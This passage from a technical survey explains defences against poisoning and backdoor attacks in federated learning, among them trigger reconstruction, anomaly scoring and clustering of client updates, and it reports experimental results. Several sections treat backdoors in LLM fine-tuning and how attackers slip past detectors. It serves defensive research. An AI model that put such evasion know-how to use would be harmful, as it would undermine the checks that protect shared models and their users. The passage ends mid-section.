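Hardening lowers the model's confidence on triggered inputs, and the threshold then rejects many of them. The threshold also rejects some clean inputs, which partly explains the lost accuracy. Most of the nine rival defences left attack success above 60%. Krum held attack success on CIFAR-10 to 18.8%, slightly better than FLIP, but its clean accuracy was only 40.3%. When each attacker took part in one round, several robust aggregation rules matched or beat FLIP at blocking attacks on CIFAR-10 and had higher accuracy, so the evidence favouring FLIP comes from persistent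 attacks.

Malicious clients do not have to cooperate, because the honest clients' extra training reaches the shared model through the average. Zhang and colleagues analyse this for a one-layer model with one honest and one malicious client. If the malicious update stays the same, hardening changes the shared weights by

$$\Delta W = \eta \sum_j z_j^{\top}\big(y_j - p(z_j)\big)$$

where $z_j$ is a clean picture with the reconstructed trigger, $y_j$ its true label and $p(z_j)$ the model's predicted probabilities. Suppose the model gives a stamped cat a 90% chance of being a bird and a 10% chance of being a cat. The bracket is then +0.9 for "cat" and −0.9 for "bird", so training weakens the link between the trigger's pixels and "bird". The paper proves that if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one, the loss on triggered inputs will be at least as high as without the defence.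 The proof sets no limit on the attack success rate and does not cover deep networks.

The quality of the reconstruction also matters in practice. In the single-round attack on CIFAR-10, training against random patches left attack success at about 81%, no better than with no defence. Training against FLIP's reconstructed patches reduced it to 7.8%, and training against the attacker's real trigger would have reduced it to 2.6%. Against persistent attackers who knew about FLIP, attack success on CIFAR-10 was 14.0%, but clean accuracy fell by 11 points to 60.1%. The paper counts this as a failed attack, though it would have succeeded if the attacker's goal had been to damage the model.

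### FedBAP: keeping up the pressure

The bracket in the formula above shrinks as the model learns to resist the reconstructed trigger, while malicious clients can keep reinforcing the real one. *FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the counter-training when its effect fades. The "benign adversarial perturbation" in its name is the change this training makes to the model.

FedBAP starts partway through training, at round 100 of 200 in the main tests. Every client searches for the smallest mask that makes the model assign its images to some target class at least 90% of the time. The server averages the clients' masks and keeps the pixels where the average is at least 0.5. Each client then fills this shared mask M with its own pattern $\Delta x_i$, chosen to change the model's internal representation of an image as much as possible.

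From then on, each selected client stamps its patch onto clean pictures and trains on them with their true labels, using the loss

$$c_t \cdot \ell\big(f(A(x, M, \Delta x_i)),\, y\big)$$

where A stamps the patch and $c_t$ sets the strength. Ordinary local training follows. The clients report their losses on stamped pictures, and the server uses the trend to adjust $c_t$, strengthening the training when the loss falls.

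Yan and colleagues tested FedBAP with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, on data that was only slightly uneven by their own scale. The table shows clean accuracy and attack success rate for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with attack success rate averaged over the last 20 rounds.

| Attack | Plain averaging | FLIP | FedBAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 85.8 / 97.9 | 86.0 / 4.4 | 90.0 / 1.6 |
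| Poisoning aimed at the most vulnerable layers (LP) | 75.0 / 91.3 | 74.7 / 8.6 | 78.6 / 2.3 |
| Trigger tuned to survive unlearning (A3FL) | 86.2 / 100 | 85.8 / 100 | 89.3 / 2.4 |

FLIP failed completely against the tuned trigger, which its paper had not tested. FedBAP also kept attack success below 3% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

Most of the benefit comes from adjusting the strength. Against the fixed patch, attack success returned to 97.3% without this adjustment, but rose only from 1.6% to 2.3% when clients used a random pattern inside the learnt mask. Random patches with random shapes had failed in the FLIP experiment, so finding the right location may matter more than the right pattern.

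Removing the backdoor probably does not explain FedBAP's higher clean accuracy. The version without adjustment or learnt patterns also gained almost three points, even though the backdoor still worked 97.9% of the time. FedBAP clients make twelve passes over their data per round instead of two, and the paper does not compare them with ordinary clients given the same amount of training. On Fashion-MNIST with 30% of clients malicious, FedBAP cut attack success from 99.9% to 0.4% but lost 1.7 points of accuracy.

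The search for masks takes even more computation. It makes 100 passes over a client's data for each possible target class, or 1,000 passes on CIFAR-10, while ordinary training in the same experiment takes about 40 passes per client in total. All clients also have to be available for the search, which is much more practical for a group of hospitals than for millions of phones.

The right strength depends on the attack, which the defender cannot see in advance. FedBAP held attack success below 6% when 40% of clients were malicious, but Yan and colleagues had raised its step size from 1 to 1.5 for the layer attack and to 3 for the tuned trigger. The step size controls how fast the strength changes. Against the tuned trigger, the backdoor tended to return at step sizes below 3, and accuracy dropped noticeably at 4. The server also takes a plain average of the reported losses, so a malicious client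 could distort the adjustment with a false report, which the paper does not test.

### FL-WBC: disturbing the weights where an attack persists

FLIP and FedBAP both need to find something close to the trigger. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, look instead at why an attack's effect can last for many rounds after the attackers have left. Let $d_t$ be the difference between the weights the model would have had without the attack and the weights it has. In one step of honest training, this difference changes approximately as

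$$d_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H)\,d_t$$

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the honest loss curves as the weights change. Where the loss is flat, H has no effect and the damage stays. Take two weights with curvatures 2 and 0, a learning rate of 0.1 and an attack that has shifted both by 1. After ten honest steps, the first shift has shrunk to 0.11, but the second is still 1.

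The full Hessian is too large to compute, so each honest client estimates the flat directions from its own training steps. If a weight's latest change is almost the same as the one before, the curvature there is probably small. The client draws random noise $\upsilon_j$ for each weight j, and adds $\eta\upsilon_j$ to the weight only if

$$\big|\Delta w_j^{\text{now}} - \Delta w_j^{\text{before}}\big| \le \eta\,|\upsilon_j|$$

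FL-WBC disturbs the weights where an attack can persist and mostly spares those that honest training is correcting. Sun and colleagues identify only one extra requirement, storing two earlier copies of the weights, so FL-WBC needs far fewer resources than searching for triggers.

In their tests on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, each round had a 10% chance of an attack, in which five of the ten clients were malicious. The attackers tried to make the model misclassify one or ten chosen images, so the results don't include an attack success rate for a trigger. With one image, FL-WBC brought the model's confidence in the wrong label below 50% within one round when clients had similar data, and within five when they did not, while reducing clean accuracy by less than 5%. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean had not done this after ten rounds. Recovery within two rounds on uneven data lowered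 accuracy by up to 15%.

Sun and colleagues expect the method to extend to backdoors because their analysis does not depend on the attacker's goal, but they did not test this. The method also relies on having rounds without malicious clients between attacks, whereas FLIP and FedBAP were tested against attackers who kept returning.

### Hardening alongside a server-side defence

Hardening does not stop a malicious client from dominating a plain average, so it works best when the server also limits the influence of a single update. Sun and colleagues combined FL-WBC with the coordinate-wise median and again removed the attack's effect within one to five rounds, which the median alone could not do. The combination reduced accuracy by less than 7%. *FedDefender* (2023) also changes honest clients' training, and it improved robustness when combined with existing server-side defences, even when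 these let malicious updates through. In *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Molina-Coronado, 2024), adversarial training and model patching on the clients reduced backdoor success more than three other defences did, but the tests covered only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

An anomaly detector might wrongly flag clients that harden their local training, because training on stamped pictures produces different updates from normal training. The FLIP and FedBAP experiments don't test hardening and anomaly detection together.

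## Scoring each client's update as an anomaly

A malicious client can skip a filter on its own device, but not one that the server applies to the updates it receives. In most detectors at this stage, the server reduces each update to a few features, combines them into an anomaly score, and drops or down-weights clients whose score is above a threshold. The simplest version uses only the update's length (its norm) and drops any update that is too long. This catches clients that send huge values but misses sign flipping, which can leave the length unchanged.

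### Why distance alone is a weak score

Another simple score is the straight-line distance between updates, which Krum uses. It works poorly for large models because honest updates differ slightly in every weight, and these small differences add up. If honest clients vary independently with standard deviation σ in each of d weights, the squared distance between two of them averages 2dσ², as *Secure-CHG* (2026) calculates. With a million weights and σ = 1, the average is 2,000,000, and individual pairs typically differ from it by about 2,800. If a malicious client shifts ten weights of an otherwise honest update by 10 each, its squared distance from the others grows by about 10 × 10² = 1,000. This is well within normal variation, even though each shift is ten standard deviations.

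Malicious clients can also hide a large change. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that outliers in many dimensions can shift the mean significantly even when nobody can identify them one by one. With d = 1,000,000 weights, every honest update lies about √d = 1,000 from the true average. If 10% of clients all send the same update, also 1,000 from the average, a distance filter keeps them because their update is no further out than the honest ones. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) uses such a filter only as a first pass, to remove points much further away than √d.

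Together, these clients move the mean by 100. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the coordinate-wise and geometric medians can also have errors that grow with √d. With enough data, the best possible estimator would have an error on the order of 0.1, regardless of the number of weights in the model.

The malicious updates stand out only along the direction they share, where honest updates typically deviate by 1 and the malicious ones by 1,000. A detector therefore needs a direction, or a small set of features, that separates the two groups. Some methods choose the features by hand. *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (2023) combines an update's length and angle with its Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute changes, which remains more meaningful in high dimensions. In *FedGraM* (2025), the server runs each client's model on a few auxiliary examples and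 removes the models whose internal representations separate the classes worst.

### DnC: the direction of greatest variation

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, find the direction from the updates themselves. Their method, Divide-and-Conquer (DnC), applies the projection from spectral signatures to clients instead of training examples. The server picks b of the model's weights at random and ignores the rest. With μ as the average update and v as the direction of greatest variation, each update $x_i$ gets the score

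$$s_i = \big((x_i - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The server then removes the c·f updates with the highest scores, where f is the assumed number of malicious clients and c is usually 1. It can repeat this with other random samples of weights, and it then averages only the updates that were not removed in any pass.

Suppose six clients, two of them malicious, train a model with two weights. The honest updates average (1, 1), but the average of all six is (2, 2). The updates vary most along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71).

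| Update | Client | After subtracting (2, 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Honest | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| (2, 1) | Honest | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | Honest | (−1, −2) | 4.5 |
| (0, 1) | Honest | (−2, −1) | 4.5 |
| (4, 4), sent twice | Malicious | (2, 2) | 8.0 |

With f = 2, the server removes both malicious updates and recovers the honest average exactly. With f = 1, it removes only one, and the result is (1.6, 1.6).

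If the malicious clients send (2, 2) instead, the average of all six updates is (1.33, 1.33) and the diagonal is still the direction of greatest variation. The malicious updates now score 0.89, while the honest updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1.39. DnC removes these two honest updates and returns (1.75, 1.75), which is further from the honest average than the undefended result of (1.33, 1.33). The damage is still smaller than (4, 4) would cause without a defence.

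The guarantee for spectral signatures carries over to DnC. If 20% of clients are malicious, it applies once the average malicious update is about 5.5 standard deviations from the average honest one. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr argue that malicious updates closer than this have no impact on accuracy. They tested DnC with 20% malicious clients who knew every honest update, and they designed one attack specifically against it. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, to the strongest attack on each defence when clients had similar data.

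| Dataset and model | Accuracy without attack | Loss, best earlier defence | Loss, DnC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 67.6% | 36.8 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 75.5% | 32.5 | 6.3 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 92.0% | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | 96.2% | 2.5 | 1.9 |

In every row, the attack designed against DnC did the most damage to it. A loss of six points is far less than the same kind of attacker inflicted on the earlier defences.

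The results changed on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each client's data comes from a different writer. Honest updates do not share a direction on this dataset, so the direction of greatest variation may reflect differences in handwriting instead of an attack. Attackers who knew the honest updates reduced accuracy with DnC from 86.6% to 7.3%. With the trimmed mean, accuracy was 57.0% under the strongest attack against that rule. When the attackers did not know the honest updates, which is more realistic, accuracy with DnC was 73.9%, higher than with any earlier rule in the study.

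Shejwalkar and Houmansadr sample the weights at random because they estimate that the computation needed to find v grows with the cube of the number of weights. *FedVal* (2023) criticises this sampling because newer attacks can do serious harm by changing only a few weights, which the sample may miss. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments used a single sample of 10,000 weights. If an attacker altered ten weights in a model with 1.7 million, such a sample would miss all ten about 94% of the time. When there are few clients, the server can avoid the cubic computation by calculating the same scores from an n × n table of inner products between the centred updates.

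### Reconstruction error

DnC compares clients only with one another, so it depends on an honest majority. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives the server an outside standard for normal updates. *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning* (2019) had already used an autoencoder on the server for this purpose. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. If trained only on normal updates, it should rebuild those well and abnormal ones badly.

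The server first trains the same model centrally on a public dataset and records the weights at every step. It shortens each record by sampling weights at random, then trains a variational autoencoder on the shortened records. This type of autoencoder maps each input to a probability distribution and draws the compressed version from it, in this case 100 numbers.

In each federated round, the server passes every client's shortened update $x_i$ through the autoencoder to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}_i$. In simplified form, the score and the rule for keeping a client are

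$$e_i = \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert^2, \qquad \text{keep client } i \text{ if } e_i \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j$$

The threshold is the round's average error. The server removes updates with errors above it and averages the rest as in FedAvg. If five clients have errors of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.8, the threshold is 2.0 and the server removes only the last client's update.

Li and colleagues tested this with 100 clients per round and heterogeneous data. In the untargeted attacks, 30 or 50 clients added noise to their updates or flipped their signs. In the backdoor attacks, 20 or 30 clients were malicious. The table shows F1 scores, which are the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with 1 as a perfect score.

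| Dataset | Added noise | Sign flipping | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| FEMNIST | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

With 30 malicious clients, an F1 score of 0.87 could mean that the detector caught all 30 and also flagged 9 of the 70 honest ones. In every untargeted test, the final models were more accurate than those trained with Krum or the geometric median. This includes the tests where half the clients were malicious, a level at which neither rule has a guarantee.

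These results depend on the autoencoder's training data, which Li and colleagues generated from the test portions of the same three datasets. This public data matched the clients' data more closely than most servers could expect. The models were also small, and the server needs a separate autoencoder for each one.

The attacks were mostly crude. Li and colleagues use an analysis of linear regression to argue that a malicious client must either send a very different update and risk detection or do little damage. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's results weaken this argument, because some of their attacks kept malicious updates within the spread of honest ones and still reduced accuracy under distance-based defences by tens of percentage points. Neither paper tested such attacks against the autoencoder.

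### Language models: probes on LoRA updates

A language model can have billions of weights, but clients that fine-tune one often train far fewer parameters. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the client freezes the original weights, trains pairs of small matrices called A and B, and adds the product of each pair to a frozen weight matrix. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained only 3.41 million LoRA parameters for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1.

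Their detector uses an even smaller part, the changes to the B matrices in the model's first layer. The server joins these into one vector, scales it to length 1 so that only its direction counts, and feeds the result $\tilde{x}$ to a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that an update is malicious:

$$s = \sigma(a^{\top}\tilde{x} + c)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probe learns a and c before federated training begins, from simulated updates labelled honest or malicious. An update counts as malicious if s is at least 0.8.

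The method has three versions. The step-level version applies the probe after each of a client's ten local training steps and keeps a running record of the results, in which older rounds count for less. The client-level version scores only the final update and averages the results over rounds. In the shadow-level version, each client also trains a second LoRA branch, which serves only for detection and never enters the shared model. If the probe flags a share ρ of the second branch's steps, the client's weight in the average is multiplied by

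$$(1-\rho)^7$$

Two flagged steps out of ten reduce the weight to 21% of its normal value, and five reduce it to less than 1%. If the average factor across a round's clients is below 0.2, the server skips the round.

Tao and colleagues simulated ten clients, three of which took part in each of 100 rounds. Honest clients trained on real chatbot conversations and malicious ones on harmful question-and-answer pairs. The table shows results for one combination of datasets, with 30% of clients malicious. Recall and false-positive rate are for Llama. "Safe answers" is the share of responses to harmful requests that a separate classifier rated safe. The last column is a helpfulness score out of 10 for Qwen2.5-7B.

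| Defence | Recall | False-positive rate | Safe answers, Llama | Safe answers, Qwen | Helpfulness, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | – | – | 75.8% | 96.2% | 5.14 |
| Plain averaging | – | – | 14.8% | 44.2% | 5.15 |
| DnC | – | – | 16.9% | 67.1% | 4.58 |
| Step-level | 98.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% | 58.5% | 5.04 |
| Client-level | 100% | 7.5% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 5.14 |
| Shadow-level | 100% | 0% | 77.1% | 96.9% | 5.17 |

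When the malicious share ranged from 20% to 50%, the shadow-level version kept recall above 99% and false positives below 1% on all four combinations of datasets. The other two versions flagged up to 18% of honest updates.

DnC is at a disadvantage in this setting. With three of ten clients malicious and three taking part in each round, malicious clients form a majority in about 18% of rounds, and no method that only compares the clients in a round can handle that. The probe avoids this problem because it scores each client separately. However, Tao and colleagues took its training examples from the same datasets as the clients' data, though without overlap, and a real server may not have such closely matched data. The probe's near-perfect recall is therefore evidence that it can recognise a kind of attack it was trained on.

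The best-performing version also relies most on the clients. A malicious client controls its own second branch, and the server cannot verify that the client trained that branch on the same data as its submitted update. Client-side filters have the same weakness. The client-level version avoids this problem by scoring the update that the server will use, but it protected Qwen much less well and did worse than DnC in this test.

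Tao and colleagues name other limits. All clients must start from the same random LoRA values used for the probe's training data, and a probe trained for one language model may not work on another. Updates also drift during training, which makes the probe less precise, so the step-level and client-level versions stop revising clients' weights after round 20. The shadow-level version avoids most of the drift but doubles memory use from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes.

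### FedLNS: reading only the normalisation layers

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses no labelled examples of attacks. The server examines only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through a language model and have few trainable parameters. It subtracts the old values of these parameters from the new ones each client returns, and the difference is the client's signature.

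The server stores the latest signature from every client it has seen. For each parameter r, it calculates the median $m_r$ of the stored values and their typical distance from that median, $d_r$ (the median absolute deviation). It then standardises the signature $s_i$ of each client in the round and takes the median size across all the parameters:

$$z_{i,r} = \frac{s_{i,r} - m_r}{d_r}, \qquad \delta_i = \operatorname{median}_r |z_{i,r}|$$

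If a parameter's median change is 0.02 and its typical distance from that median is 0.01, a client that changes it by 0.05 has a z of 3. Because δ is a median, it is high only if a client is unusual in at least half of the parameters.

The server next fits one bell-shaped group to the standardised signatures, and then two. It chooses between the two fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. If one group is enough, the server keeps every client. Otherwise it keeps only the group with the lower median δ.

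The stored signatures help when most of the clients drawn for a round happen to be malicious. In the tests, 20 of 200 clients took part in each round, and if 40% of the 200 were malicious, malicious clients would outnumber honest ones in roughly one round in nine. The stored signatures cover many more clients than a single round does, and most of those clients are honest, so the server can still identify the honest group. The server therefore leaves the model unchanged until it has signatures from 100 clients.

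The malicious clients replaced every word or word fragment that the model should predict with a random one. The table shows perplexity when 40% of clients are malicious. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model and training text | Similar data: best rival | Similar data: FedLNS | Uneven data: best rival | Uneven data: FedLNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, WikiText | 1,450 | 1,282 | 1,580 | 1,287 |
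| BERT-style, Tiny Shakespeare | 726 | 698 | 732 | 658 |
| LLaMA-style, Stack Overflow | 229 | 217 | 233 | 220 |

On the GPT-style model with similar data, raising the share of malicious clients from 0% to 40% increased perplexity by 2.8% with FedLNS, 16.7% with MultiKrum and 28.0% with plain averaging. Li, Park and colleagues gave MultiKrum and the trimmed mean the true share of malicious clients, but FedLNS does not need this information.

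The evidence is still limited. The paper evaluates the final models but does not report recall or false-positive rates, so it is unclear how many honest clients the filter rejects. The models were also weak. Even without attackers, the GPT-style model had a perplexity of 1,247, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,247 equally likely options. The attack, which used random targets, was crude. The threat model also excludes clients that imitate honest signatures or return under new identities.

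### Where to set the threshold

A good score still needs a threshold, and the methods above set theirs in different ways.

| Threshold | Example | Must the server know f? | When nobody is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Safe-FedLLM: 0.8 | No, but it needs examples to choose the value | Flags honest clients at the detector's usual error rate |
| Fixed number or quantile | DnC: the c·f highest scores | Yes | Removes c·f honest clients |
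| Average score in the round | Li and colleagues' autoencoder | No | Removes every client above the average |
| One group or two | FedLNS | No, but most stored signatures must be honest | Can keep everyone |

A fixed threshold is easy to apply but can become outdated. Honest updates shrink as the model converges, so a distance limit that is strict early in training becomes lenient later. A probe that uses only an update's direction avoids this problem, but Tao and colleagues found that theirs became less precise as training went on.

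A quantile threshold adapts to the size of the updates but always removes the same share of clients. Suppose the server assumes that f = 20 of 100 clients are malicious and removes that many. If only 5 are malicious, it removes at least 15 honest clients in every round, and if 30 are, it keeps at least 10 malicious ones. A server that does not know the true number has to choose which error to risk. A high guess is usually safer when honest clients have similar data, because the remaining honest updates carry much of the same information as those removed.

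A threshold set at the average error adapts to each round without knowing f, but it almost always removes at least one client. If five honest clients have errors of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, it removes two of them. Li and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy very little when all clients were honest. A more serious weakness is that one extreme error can raise the average enough for a moderately malicious update to pass. FedLNS uses the median and median absolute deviation, which extreme values affect much less.

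Checking whether the clients form one group or two should, in principle, avoid needless removals. But in FedLNS's tests, always splitting them into two gave nearly identical results, so the benefit of the extra step is unproven. The method also relies on malicious clients forming a separate group, and when data is heterogeneous, the smaller group may consist of honest clients with unusual data. Removing the same clients repeatedly would leave the model without their data, much as robust aggregation rules can neglect rare classes. Down-weighting suspicious clients, as Safe-FedLLM does, makes such mistakes less harmful but also lets some of the malicious updates through.

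## Clustering updates to find a malicious group

An anomaly score for a single client can miss how closely clients resemble one another. In a clustering defence, the server groups similar updates and decides which group to exclude. Choosing the group is harder than forming the groups, because similar updates may come from honest clients with similar data or from clients controlled by one attacker.

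### Measuring similarity

Most of these methods use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two updates:

$$\cos(u_i,u_j) = \frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the updates do not affect it.

Suppose six clients train a model with three weights. Four honest clients send (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1). Their updates have the same first value, and the other values reflect each client's own data. Two colluding clients send (−1, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 0). The cosine similarity is 0 or 0.5 between any two honest clients, −0.71 between an honest and a colluding client, and 1 between the two colluding clients. Straight-line distance would miss the collusion, because the two malicious updates are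 2 apart, as are the first two honest ones.

A clustering algorithm would probably separate the four honest clients from the other two. The server could then exclude the pair either because it is the smaller group or because its members are too similar to each other. Both criteria would identify the malicious clients here, but they depend on opposite assumptions about honest clients.

### Trusting the majority or suspecting the copies

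*AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) assumes that honest clients send similar values and outnumber malicious ones. For each value that clients upload, the server splits the clients' numbers into clusters and measures the distance between the cluster centres. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the server labels the value indicative, meaning that poisoning may have affected it. In the example, with a threshold of 2, only the first weight is indicative, because its centres, 1 and −2, are 3 apart. The server then clusters the clients using only the indicative values and treats the majority group as honest and the rest as suspect.

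Shen and colleagues tested Auror on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with 10% to 30% of clients mislabelling one class as another. Auror found every malicious client, and the final model lost at most three percentage points of accuracy. The threshold and the smallest number of malicious clients that Auror can detect reliably both depend on the dataset.

The assumption suits clients with similar data and verified identities. If the attacker in the example enrols three more clients, the malicious group has five members and the server excludes the four honest ones. Auror can also exclude honest clients when there is no attacker. If eight general hospitals and two children's hospitals train a model together, the children's hospitals may form the smaller group.

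Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, assume that attackers can enrol as many fake clients, or sybils, as they like. In one demonstration, ten honest clients each held a single digit from MNIST, and malicious clients labelled 1s as 7s. With one malicious client, the model misclassified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. Adding a second raised the figure to 96.2%, because only one honest client had correctly labelled 1s.

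The FoolsGold defence assumes that honest clients have different data, while sybils share a goal and so send unusually similar updates. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds, because two sybils may send different updates in one round but similar updates overall. It then computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between the totals for clients $i$ and $j$, giving more weight to the parts of the output layer that most affect predictions. Client $i$'s highest similarity to any other client is $v_i$.

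An honest client may resemble a sybil by chance. If $v_j > v_i$, the server therefore multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$ when judging client i, a step the paper calls pardoning. The client's weight in the sum of updates starts as

$$a_i = \frac{1-\max_j c_{ij}}{\max_k\big(1-\max_j c_{kj}\big)}$$

The last step pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. At the default setting, a client with $a_i$ below about 0.38 gets no weight, and one above about 0.62 gets full weight. In the six-client example, each honest client's highest similarity is 0.5, so it gets full weight, while the colluding clients get none. Adding more copies would not change this. Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold still prevented the attack when 990 sybils joined ten honest clients.

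It also kept attack success below 1% as the overlap between clients' data varied, even when every honest client had a random sample of all classes. But the weights are relative, which can hurt honest clients with nearly identical data. Suppose most clients have a highest similarity of 0.90, while two hospitals that share patients have one of 0.98. The hospitals' $a_i$ is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2, so both get no weight even though nobody is malicious.

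FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, who has no partner sending similar updates. In one such test, on network traffic, it penalised an honest client for colluding with the attacker. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a defence that handles a small number of attackers, such as MultiKrum. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out another limitation, which is the number of comparisons needed to check every pair of clients. There are 4,950 pairs for 100 clients and about 50 million for 10,000, and the server also has to store the data it compares.

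### Attackers close to the average

Small coordinated shifts are hard to detect with any method based on distance or direction. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, prove that such a malicious update can be closer to the true average, in both distance and direction, than some honest updates are. The signs of its entries may still reveal it. If honest values for a weight average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a malicious value of −0.05 is well within the normal range but has the opposite sign to the average. When this happens across many weights, the update has noticeably more negative entries than honest ones.

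SignGuard first discards updates shorter than a tenth of the median length or longer than three times it. The server also picks 10% of the weights at random and calculates what share of each update's entries for those weights is positive, negative or zero. It clusters clients on these three numbers with Mean-Shift, an algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups set in advance, and keeps only the largest group. It then averages the updates that pass both filters, after shortening any that exceed the median length.

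Xu and colleagues tested SignGuard with 50 clients that had similar data, ten of them malicious. The table gives the best accuracy, in per cent, that a ResNet-18 reached during training on CIFAR-10. In the hybrid attack, two sets of malicious clients send different updates that together steer the plain average to a value the attacker chose.

| Defence | No attack | Sign flipping | Small coordinated shifts | Hybrid |
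|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.2 | 79.6 | 55.9 | 17.2 |
| MultiKrum | 93.1 | 92.4 | 42.6 | 50.4 |
| DnC | 92.7 | 84.8 | 47.4 | 36.6 |
| SignGuard | 93.0 | 88.6 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| SignGuard with cosine similarity | 93.2 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 92.3 |

DnC had lost only about six points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its own paper, so its results depend heavily on the attack and the model. SignGuard was weakest against sign flipping, where it kept 39% of malicious updates and only 69% of honest ones. About half the entries in an honest ResNet-18 update are positive, so reversing every sign hardly changes the shares of positive and negative entries. When SignGuard also used each update's cosine similarity to a reference, such as the previous round's average, it kept only 10% of malicious updates.

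This version rejected more than a fifth of honest updates under every attack for which the paper gives figures. Accuracy barely fell, probably because the remaining clients had the same kind of data. Xu and colleagues expect SignGuard to exclude more honest updates when clients' data are heterogeneous, and losing those updates would then reduce accuracy more.

### Honest clients in natural groups

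Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSight*, describe heterogeneous clients as forming natural groups. In keyboard prediction, people who write about the same topic send similar updates, and someone with an unusual vocabulary may form a group of one. Keeping only the largest group would remove all the others. DeepSight instead estimates how varied the data behind each update was. An attacker has to repeat a backdoor often for the model to learn it, which makes the malicious data less varied. In one of the paper's examples, five words from a vocabulary of 50,000 make up half of a malicious client's training labels.

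The estimate comes from the output layer, which has one neuron per class. Training on an example of a class changes that class's neuron the most. For each class c, the server adds up the absolute changes to the neuron's parameters to get $E_c$, then computes its share

$$C_c = \frac{E_c^2}{\sum_k E_k^2}$$

For each update, the server counts the classes whose $C_c$ is more than max(0.01, 1/P) times the largest, where P is the number of classes. An update is suspicious if its count is below half the median count. With ten classes, a class counts if its $E_c$ is more than about 32% of the largest. A client whose $E_c$ values all lie between 2 and 4 therefore has a count of 10, while a client with one value of 10 and nine of 2 has a count of 1. If the median count is 8, the cut-off is 4, so only the second client's update is suspicious. Scaling up an entire update would not change its count.

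The server also groups clients whose training data appear similar. It uses three kinds of evidence: the shares $C_c$, the cosine similarity of changes to the output layer's biases, and the change in each model's predictions on 20,000 random inputs. Random inputs work because training heavily on one class makes a client's model more likely to predict that class for any input. The server clusters the clients on each kind of evidence with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without being given their number in advance, and combines the results.

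DeepSight accepts or rejects each group of updates as a whole, depending on the share of suspicious members. A small honest group can therefore survive, and an honest client that looks suspicious can be accepted along with its group. The server then clips the accepted updates to limit the effect of backdoors trained too weakly to stand out. Rieger and colleagues report that DeepSight stopped the backdoor attacks they tested with a negligible effect on the model's normal performance.

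The method can still confuse narrow data with poisoned data. If ten honest clients hold one class each and ninety hold all ten classes, the ten clients with one class will look suspicious. If every client holds a single digit, as in Fung and colleagues' demonstration, the median count is about 1, and no client, including the attacker, falls below half of that.

### Correcting the detector's mistakes

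Other recent designs try to limit the damage from mistakes that the initial grouping will make. *FedDLAD* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) compares the clients' full models by cosine distance, then divides clients into trusted and untrusted groups using a neighbour-based outlier score instead of ordinary clusters. A client's score is high when it is only loosely connected to its nearest neighbours.

The server then checks every weight separately in both groups. With $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ as the lower and upper quartiles of the clients' values, it reverses the sign of any value outside

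$$\big[\,Q_1-\mu(Q_3-Q_1),\ \ Q_3+\mu(Q_3-Q_1)\,\big]$$

where μ sets the width of the range. If the quartiles are 0.1 and 0.3 and μ is 1.5, the range runs from −0.2 to 0.6, and a value of 0.9 becomes −0.9. This counteracts a malicious change but also reverses an unusual honest one. Finally, the server averages the trusted updates and pardons the untrusted ones most similar to that average, provided that the similarity is positive.

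Ding and colleagues used 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, with half taking part in each round. The table shows the effect of adding each step when the clients' data were heterogeneous. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, both in per cent.

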